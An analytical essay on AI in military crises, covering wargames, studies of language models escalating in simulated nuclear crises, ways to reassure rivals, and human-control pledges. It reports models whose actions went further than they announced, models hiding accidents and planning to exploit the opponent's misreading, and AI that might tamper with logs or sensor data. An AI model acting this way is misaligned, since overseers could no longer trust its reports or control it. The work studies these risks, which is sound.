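Logs could provide better evidence. Leys discusses a proposal by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to fit autonomous weapons with an "audit trail" that explains their actions. He points out that the explanation is of limited use if a malfunction has already led to a conflict. The government could also forge the logs, and an AI with its own goals might tamper with them. Logs would be more convincing if a neutral party had automatically received copies before the sinking. An agreement on incidents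 could arrange this, but few navies would want an outsider to hold a record of how their boats choose targets.

Standing the system down is the most convincing step because it removes the means of a further attack. Suppose an innocent government would recall its whole uncrewed fleet to port eight times in ten, and a guilty one, which needs the boats, only once in ten. If the government recalls the fleet, the rival's estimate of the chance that it is guilty falls from 60 to about 16 per cent. The rival can also see from space that the boats are in port. But the government gives up part of its defences in the middle of a crisis and has to trust the rival not to take advantage.

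### What people did in wargames

Wargames give mixed evidence on whether machines make crises calmer. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was crewed and that the four people on board were lost.

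None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, while all of the other three did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to strike, this split would occur by chance once in 35 times. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. But they worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks. In a follow-up survey, 158 US military officers also chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

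Real events fit this pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the next month. However, Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports his argument that leaders are more willing to start confrontations when their own people are not at risk, so conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense.

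In the wargame, however, the target was a machine that people flew by remote control, and the teams stayed calm largely because they had lost nobody. In the earlier example, the boat attacked a coastguard crew, and their government has no similar reason to stay calm just because the boat was uncrewed.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND paper by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, reports a tentative finding that the risk of escalation was generally lower where people still made most of the decisions, because they had more time to find a way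 out and understood signals better.

The two wargames can be reconciled, because uncrewed systems may calm a crisis when people decide how to respond to their loss but worsen it when other machines decide. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide that losing a drone did not justify a war. An autonomous system that returns fire within seconds leaves no time for that decision, and it may have no rule that treats a lost machine as less serious than a lost crew.

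Players in RAND's game also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. In principle, a state could signal restraint by reducing autonomy. But the rival cannot see the setting, and if it could, it might interpret the change as weakness.

In a newer set of exercises, much depended on who the players thought was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Of these, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attacker was unknown at first. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

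The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. They asked for tools to distinguish an accident from an intentional attack, and for a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand. The discussions had no comparison group, so they show what experienced people think they would need, but not how often they would choose war.

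CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes another experiment, a set of crisis games that the Washington think tank ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The games varied how much AI a rival great power had integrated into its forces, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The result suggests that AI in a rival's forces does not alarm people by itself, but the games did not vary whether the AI might act on its own.

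None of these wargames directly tested the explanation "our AI did it", which would mean showing players a deadly act by a rival's system and varying the explanation and evidence they received. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closer, with survey experiments on how a weapon's autonomy affects blame when a mistake kills civilians. But the respondents were members of the American public who were asked about blame for drone operators, and a rival government deciding whether to retaliate may judge very differently.

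### Showing restraint before a crisis

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that powerful AI will let it dominate them permanently. They accept that such dominance may be impossible and that the fear of it could still cause a preventive war. They focus mainly on what the American government would do with its AI, so their methods need to be tested separately for cases where the AI has its own goals.

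A promise not to attack has to survive shifts in both power and intentions. A penalty that restrains the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. New leaders may want different things, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once they can win easily. A software update could change an AI's goals even faster.

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by crushing its rival. If it would lose 20 by breaking a public promise not to attack, it still gains 80 overall, so the promise restrains it only if the loss is at least 100. Spending 20 in advance to show goodwill works even less well, because the money is gone whatever the government does later, and attacking would still gain it 100. An aggressive government also has more reason than a peaceful one to spend the 20, because it needs to avoid a preventive war until it can crush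 its rival.

A more promising option is a deposit that the government forfeits if it attacks. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users could still run programs on the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the value of permanent dominance, and a state strong enough to crush its rival might be able to take the chips back.

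Most of these measures would do little to restrain an AI with its own goals, because it has no reputation with voters and may not care what its government forfeits. The proposals to appoint officials known for restraint and to give Congress more say over a first strike would not restrain it much either. The chips are a partial exception, since a system that ran on them and wanted to keep running would have something to lose, unless it had copies elsewhere.

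Another proposal is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. This would address the AI's goals, but training does not reliably produce the behaviour such documents describe, and anyone who holds the model's internal parameters can cheaply undo that training. The rival would also have to believe that the United States had no secret system that lacked this rule.

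"Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They work only if they recognise an attack correctly, and Patell and Guest warn that both the owner and the enemy would have reason to deceive them. An AI that wanted to start a war would have the same reason, and it might control the sensor data. A geofence, which disables a weapon outside a set area, is harder to fool because it only has to establish where the weapon is. It would suit the patrol boat, but a geofence that kept a nuclear missile out of the rival's territory would also prevent it from retaliating there.

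Patell and Guest also describe a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The switch would not depend on the AI's cooperation, and could stop an AI system that relied on those data centres. But an enemy that faked the signal could disable American forces just before attacking. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept their more drastic proposals today.

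They are more hopeful about cases in which the rival is uncertain whether the United States will gain such power or would abuse it. Modest measures might then be enough to keep the rival below the point at which it would attack. This argument is persuasive, and it also applies to the AI. In the earlier example, the rival only has to lower its estimate of the chance that the AI will attack from 0.10 to just under 0.06 for the combined chance to fall below 0.2, so it does not need proof that the AI will never attack.

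By the 3/*n* rule, about 50 simulated crises without an unprovoked attack would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. A defence ministry could run 50 simulations in a day, but the rival would still need a reason to trust them. The count would restart from zero after the next software update.

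## How language models behave in simulated crises

A ministry that used 50 simulated crises to reassure a rival would be assuming that an AI system behaves the same way in a real crisis. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises since 2024, and their work provides some evidence of how the models behave in simulations and how much that behavior depends on the setup.

Two early studies shaped the later ones. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models run invented nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models responded to one another over a simulated fortnight by choosing from 27 set actions, which ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and their escalations followed no predictable pattern. A few simulations ended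 in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

Later experimenters separated a model's announcements from its actions, repeated identical questions, and changed the country or the language while keeping the rest of the crisis the same. These methods help show whether a model's aggression comes from the model or from the game.

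### Twenty-one games between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resemble those of the early Cold War. One has 1,944 warheads and a cautious president, and the other has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a premier whom the instructions describe as unpredictable.

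In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an action, and then chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored each step between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. Every action scored 125 or higher carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that would push it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

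| | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Threats against cities (850 or above) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of 14 appearances, because a model that plays itself appears twice in one game. Claude never reached all-out war, and Payne describes this as a bright line the model kept to. But by the 3/*n* rule, 14 appearances without an all-out attack show only that Claude's rate was below about 21 per cent.

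GPT-5.2 reached all-out war (1,000) twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule. The model had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in the other. In several footnotes, however, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The accident explanation is more convincing, because 725 is exactly three steps below 1,000, the largest jump the rule allows, and because the model described strikes limited to military targets when it gave its reasons. Gemini made the only deliberate all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the enemy was about to strike first.

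### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline within the story. In these, GPT-5.2 typically peaked at step 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) and lost all four of its games against the other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it typically peaked at 900 and won six of its eight games. It reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, and nine of the fourteen appearances were always going to reach 450, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 330 times.

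In one game, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 would get all of the contested mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The deadline games also used different stories from the other games, as Payne acknowledges. Two of the four stories contained wording that came close to a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. In one, the wording was that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other, that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the first of these stories without an enforced deadline. That supports his view that the deadline mattered, but he reports it only in passing.

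### Threats, concessions and accidents

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side retreat. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level acts. For acts at 450 or above, the rate was 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" came before de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases (27 per cent).

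These figures are weaker evidence against deterrence than they appear. A threat that stopped an opponent from escalating counts here as a failure unless the opponent also de-escalated. Judging the threats also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. If that rate were 10 per cent, the nuclear threats would have worked rather well.

Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which models chose 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their actions.

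The models' actions also did not always match their announcements. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 on the ladder went further than it had announced. This matters for assurance because a rival that learned to trust Claude's announcements in minor disputes would often have been misled in more serious ones.

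Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The instructions prompted models that had an accident to consider telling the other side, but none did. In the patrol boat example, the difficulty was instead that a rival might not believe a truthful explanation. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and some models planned to exploit this misunderstanding. Gemini, for example, wrote that it would use its new reputation for recklessness to consolidate its gains.

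Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for signalling. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent, or 20 games out of 21, for both. Both sides signalled in 20 games, and at least one side reached 450 on the escalation ladder, the threshold for "use", in 20 games. But threats against cities rank above 450, so they count as "use" even if nobody fired a weapon. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times, so the share of games with an actual strike may be below 95 per cent. Axios also applies the 25 per cent rate of de-escalation to cases in which an enemy had used nuclear weapons, but that rate covers every nuclear-level act,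 including announcements.

### The same question, five times over

Long games produce few data points, because each one is expensive and every turn depends on the last. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asks models thousands of separate multiple-choice questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by naming different countries and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

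In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state to choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and nearly all of these recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

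Models that were cautious in one respect were often forceful in another, so it would be hard to place them on a single scale from dove to hawk. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

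The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness in their answers.

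A model can have a strong preference and still show low agreement across runs. If a model gave its favourite answer to every prompt with probability 0.85, all five runs would match about 0.85⁵ = 44 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed figure. At least four runs would match on 84 per cent of prompts, but the actual share was 67 per cent. The models therefore had clear favourites on some prompts, while on others their answers were close to random. A leader who consults such a model once cannot tell which kind of prompt she has written.

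On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect than changing the country. This increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change it significantly for the other five models.

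### A launch decision in Japanese

Translating a prompt adds no new information about the crisis, so the prompt's language should matter less than the country in it. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested this with nine models and a simple game. Alpha and Beta compete for a resource called "oranium". Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and Beta cannot retaliate. The model advises Alpha in the tenth and final round, after nine rounds of rising tension. A nuclear launch wins the game immediately. The instructions state that the leadership expects to win and do not mention civilians or ethics.

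Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed the launch. In one version Alpha is losing, with 10 per cent of the resource to its opponent's 55. In another each side has 30 per cent, and in the third Alpha is winning by 55 to 10. He ran each version 30 times in each language. The table shows how often five of the models launched, as a percentage of runs, first in English and then in Japanese.

| | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
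|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

The other four models (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in most runs whatever the language. Switching from English to another language did not always make models more restrained. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

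Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. It had launched in 40 per cent of earlier runs, which had no instruction about reasoning. The gap between English and Japanese suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. But telling the model to do all its analysis in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, had nearly as large an effect as switching from English to Japanese.

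When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the moral cost of a launch. In English too, it launched less often when its reasoning contained moral words. Among the runs in which Alpha was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 with such words and 11 of the 17 without them. The words may not have caused the decision, since Touchent chose the list after reading the answers, and a model that has settled on restraint may add moral words afterwards. The prompts were translated by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have introduced differences that favour Claude models. Gemini's fall from 53 to 13 per cent suggests that translation is not the whole explanation.

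The game contains no threat of retaliation that could explain a model's restraint, so the results bear more on assurance than on deterrence. A rival without nuclear weapons would want to know whether Alpha's adviser was Claude Opus or GPT-5.2.

### What the games rewarded

A model instructed to win will tend to do whatever the rules reward. In Payne's games, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. A concession therefore lost ground unless the other side conceded even more. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities counted only as an ordinary nuclear threat, and this rule made the first strike more valuable. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but the score did not include destroyed cities, so the rules set *w*, the weight on a country's cities in the earlier example, to zero.

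Payne suggests that the models never conceded because their training makes surrender hard to learn, or because they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's scoring made refusing to concede good play. The scenarios also favored refusal, by warning that backing down would lead allies to defect or bring down the regime.

Some of the behaviour must come from the models rather than the rules, because the models responded differently to the same rules. In a scenario about a test of alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory.

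### One model in three experiments

For deterrence, it matters whether such a difference amounts to a goal. Each model may have a stable strategic disposition, such as caution, or it may play whatever role the prompt gives it. All three large experiments included GPT-5.2, so its behavior can be compared across them.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | No deadline | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 appearances |
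| Payne | Deadline | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Real states, no score | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Touchent | Already winning, Beta unable to retaliate, prompt in English | 100 per cent of runs |

Behaviour can change this much while preferences stay fixed. Suppose GPT-5.2 assigns a loss of 60 to a nuclear strike and 100 to defeat, and that a strike would prevent defeat. If turns remain and it estimates an even chance of recovering without a strike, holding back has an expected loss of 50, which is less than 60, so it holds back. If it is behind on the last turn, holding back means a loss of 100, so it strikes. The deadline effect therefore doesn't prove that the model's goals changed. Payne similarly thinks that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, although he accepts that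 nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

That account fails in Touchent's game. When Alpha is already winning, it loses almost nothing by holding back, so a model that counted a strike as a loss of 60 would not launch. The account holds only if the 60 came entirely from fear of retaliation, since Beta cannot retaliate. GPT-5.2 would then have one consistent aim, to achieve whatever the prompt asks for at the least risk to its own side. That aim fits all four rows of the table and resembles the pursuit of a passing mark that investigators found in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the objective came from the people who wrote the prompt.

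Claude Opus 4.6 gives the best evidence that a model can act on a preference its prompt did not supply. In its 30 English runs with the two sides level, it was told to win and could have done so by launching, but it never launched. In one run it reasoned that "a tie is an acceptable outcome" because a tie avoided nuclear destruction. Strictly, putting that preference ahead of the instruction to win is a small case of misalignment, although most people would welcome it.

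But how readily this restraint gives way depends on the language of the scenario. When Alpha was losing, Opus launched in 90 per cent of English runs and 43 per cent of Japanese ones, with identical stakes. In Portuguese, it launched in 30 per cent of runs even when the sides were level. In English, Claude Haiku launched in 3 of 30 runs when Alpha was losing and 10 of 30 when the sides were level. A fixed reluctance would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. Opus repeatedly leaned against nuclear use, but translating the scenario changed its launch rate so much that this leaning is hardly a fixed goal.

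### Playing the part

Some of the evidence for distinct personalities comes from the text the models were given for the simulation. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. In one remark, Gemini referred to its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase taken word for word from the profile of the premier it was playing. Payne offers another remark, about an unpredictable reputation, as an example of Gemini's approach, but according to the footnote, Claude made it while playing the same role. Claude once explained an escalation by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'".

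Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This argument has some force, because the script does not explain why Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 never. But the script does explain much of the vocabulary, so a model's most vivid sentences often reflect the prompt rather than the model's character.

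The country effects that Jensen and colleagues found also look like role-playing. In a sample of answers that the team read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model that recommends nuclear threats more often when advising North Korea may be predicting what North Korea would do. This could even be good advice, since states have different doctrines. The team avoids calling the differences bias.

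Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tried to measure the models' goals. They had eight models play the roles of six parties to the dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland, in 3,604 games. They then used inverse game theory, which looks for the weights that best explain a player's choices, to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own material gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping commitments. The method can produce weights for any player, so the estimates reveal a goal only if they still predict the player's choices when the wording changes.

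All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level. Models with stable goals might still respond this way, since news of likely coercion would arguably alarm a steady human leader too. The same defence applies to most framing experiments, but not to Touchent's, where only the language changed.

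A model that controlled a missile and was only playing an aggressive premier would still fire the missile, so role-playing should not reassure anyone. If the aggression comes from the prompt, a military can reduce it by rewriting the prompt and testing again, but if it comes from the model, the military needs a different model.

### Invented stakes and missing people

No lives were at stake in any of these experiments, and the models had good reason to infer this. Touchent presented his crisis as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model may therefore recommend in a game what it would refuse to discuss as a policy. A real crisis would not necessarily bring back the refusal, because officers often present real plans as hypothetical scenarios, and a model may treat such a plan as another game.

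RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a comment by Leo Keay, argues that the results from King's College offer limited insight into real escalation because the scenarios are so abstract. Keay gives his model doctrine, historical cases and detailed future conflicts, such as an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. In his simulations, nuclear first use tends to come when a side is about to lose a regional war, and the strikes usually remain limited. He reports similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but this agreement is not independent confirmation because he also gave the model lessons from wargames. His results are further evidence of how much the instructions matter, since they show that richer instructions can produce a more restrained game.

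A matched group of human players would improve these studies more than a more detailed scenario would. The studies by Payne, by Jensen and colleagues, and by Touchent have no such group, so they can compare models with each other but cannot show whether people would have done better. People also use nuclear weapons in games, as some groups did in the war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran. Nobody has had a few dozen officers play under Payne's rules to see how many would concede when every concession loses points. Without that comparison, the eight unused steps are hard to interpret.

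*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares language models with people in a simulated crisis. Both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Mistral's model escalated most between rounds and Qwen's least, with the humans in between. In political decisions, most of the models favoured diplomacy and coordination much as the people did, but in economic ones Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned more towards sanctions. Because people also escalated as the crisis went on, the finding that Rivera's models escalated at first is less alarming than it would otherwise be.

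### Results that go out of date

By October 2026, newer models had replaced those in Payne's games. Touchent's experiment included somewhat later models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1), but he ran it on a single day, 1 March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, which went beyond their limits in the cyber-security tests, are newer than any model in these crisis experiments.

Models from one developer can differ widely, so results from an old model are a poor guide to how its successor will behave. Touchent tested three Claude models on the same day, with the same English prompt and the two sides evenly matched, and they launched in 0, 33 and 93 per cent of runs. A test has to use the model that will be deployed, with the instructions it will have in service. Payne has published his code, and Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, so a ministry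 with access to a newer model could put it through the same crises before relying on it.

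## What human control achieves when AI gives the advice

Even a state that had tested its AI thoroughly would probably keep a person between the AI and the missiles. How much that person can prevent depends largely on what happens if they do nothing.

When a person makes the decision to fire, the weapon cannot fire until they give the order. The US Defense Department called this person "in the loop" in 2012, meaning that an operator must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" has only a veto, so the system acts unless they stop it. A person who only supervises can review the system's record and switch it off between engagements, but cannot stop a particular shot.

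Suppose an officer has time to examine 75 per cent of false alarms and recognises 80 per cent of those she examines as false. If missiles launch only on her order, 0.75 × 0.2 = 15 per cent of false alarms lead to a launch. If she has only a veto, the figure is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8) = 40 per cent, because missiles also launch whenever she runs out of time. If she only supervises, it is 100 per cent. In a real attack, requiring her order is a disadvantage, because the force does not launch if she is too slow.

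### What states have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) points out that they did not specify how this should work in practice. The statement also covers only the decision, so it would allow an AI system to detect an attack, judge whether it was real and recommend a response.

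Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some kind of commitment. The wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* and, for India, from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| State | Commitment | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use | Covered, but with no definition of what the human must do |
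| Britain | June 2022: "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Covered only by the joint paper and a 2024 summit document, both described below |
| France | August 2022: the joint paper, which France cited again in 2026 | Covered where "critical", a word the paper leaves undefined |
| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Not mentioned separately |
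| China | November 2025: humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons stay "under human control" | Not mentioned |
| India | October 2026: "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Covered only by the 2024 summit document, which Pakistan endorsed |

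In their joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The 2024 summit document, which all three also endorsed, repeats this language. "Informing" is the most important word in these texts because it extends the commitment to the people who handle warnings. But an officer who forwards an AI's summary without checking it is arguably involved in informing the president.

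American law is narrower. Under Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Execution comes after the decision, so this principle would not stop a president from deciding on an AI's advice alone. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. According to the legislation tracker AGORA, the section's official heading begins "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally gives to statements of opinion.

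Israel and North Korea are missing from the Arms Control Association's list. Both voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The United States, Russia, Britain and France also voted against it, while 118 states voted for it. Russia also objects, rightly, to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it.

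### What Petrov knew

When the Soviet warning system gave its false alarm in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He did not control any missiles. The system first showed one American missile and then four more. Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve hundreds, and he knew the satellite system was new. Ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

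Petrov kept a false report from reaching superiors who would have had only minutes to assess it. They would still have had to decide whether to launch, so we can't know that he alone prevented a war. A state could remove Petrov's post and still honour a pledge that humans will make the final decision.

### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov's doubts were more reasonable than they might seem, even for a warning system with a good technical record. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years.

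Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms on the remaining days. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 per cent.

An officer who knew only that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might draw almost the opposite conclusion.

An alarm is much more likely to be right in a crisis. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100, an alarm from the same equipment is right about 91 per cent of the time. The officer therefore has to know how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which the sensor doesn't measure. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge the threat. If the officer also relies on an AI system for her view of the political situation, she has little else to check the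 alarm against.

Better software would still help. Agahi describes a Northrop Grumman project that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi also describes proposals for AI that would recognise a faulty sensor. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that a peacetime alarm is real from 1 to 9 per cent. More importantly, a false alarm would come about once in 27 years instead of once in three, although the officer on duty when it came would probably never have seen one before.

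### How people respond to a reliable machine

Psychologists have found that a good automated aid can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a monitoring task with and without an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. As Horowitz recounts, people with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

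A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position closer to Petrov's. They worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis had 25 warning indicators, and participants had under two minutes to decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but participants who saw the assessment were told that the chance of a nuclear launch was 67 per cent and that a pre-emptive strike was recommended.

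| What participants had | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| An AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

Four good predictions more than tripled the launch rate, and one visible failure removed the effect. However, each figure comes from only a few dozen people, and 68 per cent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human. Some people may defer to any adviser with a good record, in which case removing the AI would not solve the problem. Even with the reliable adviser, more than two-thirds of participants rejected its recommendation.

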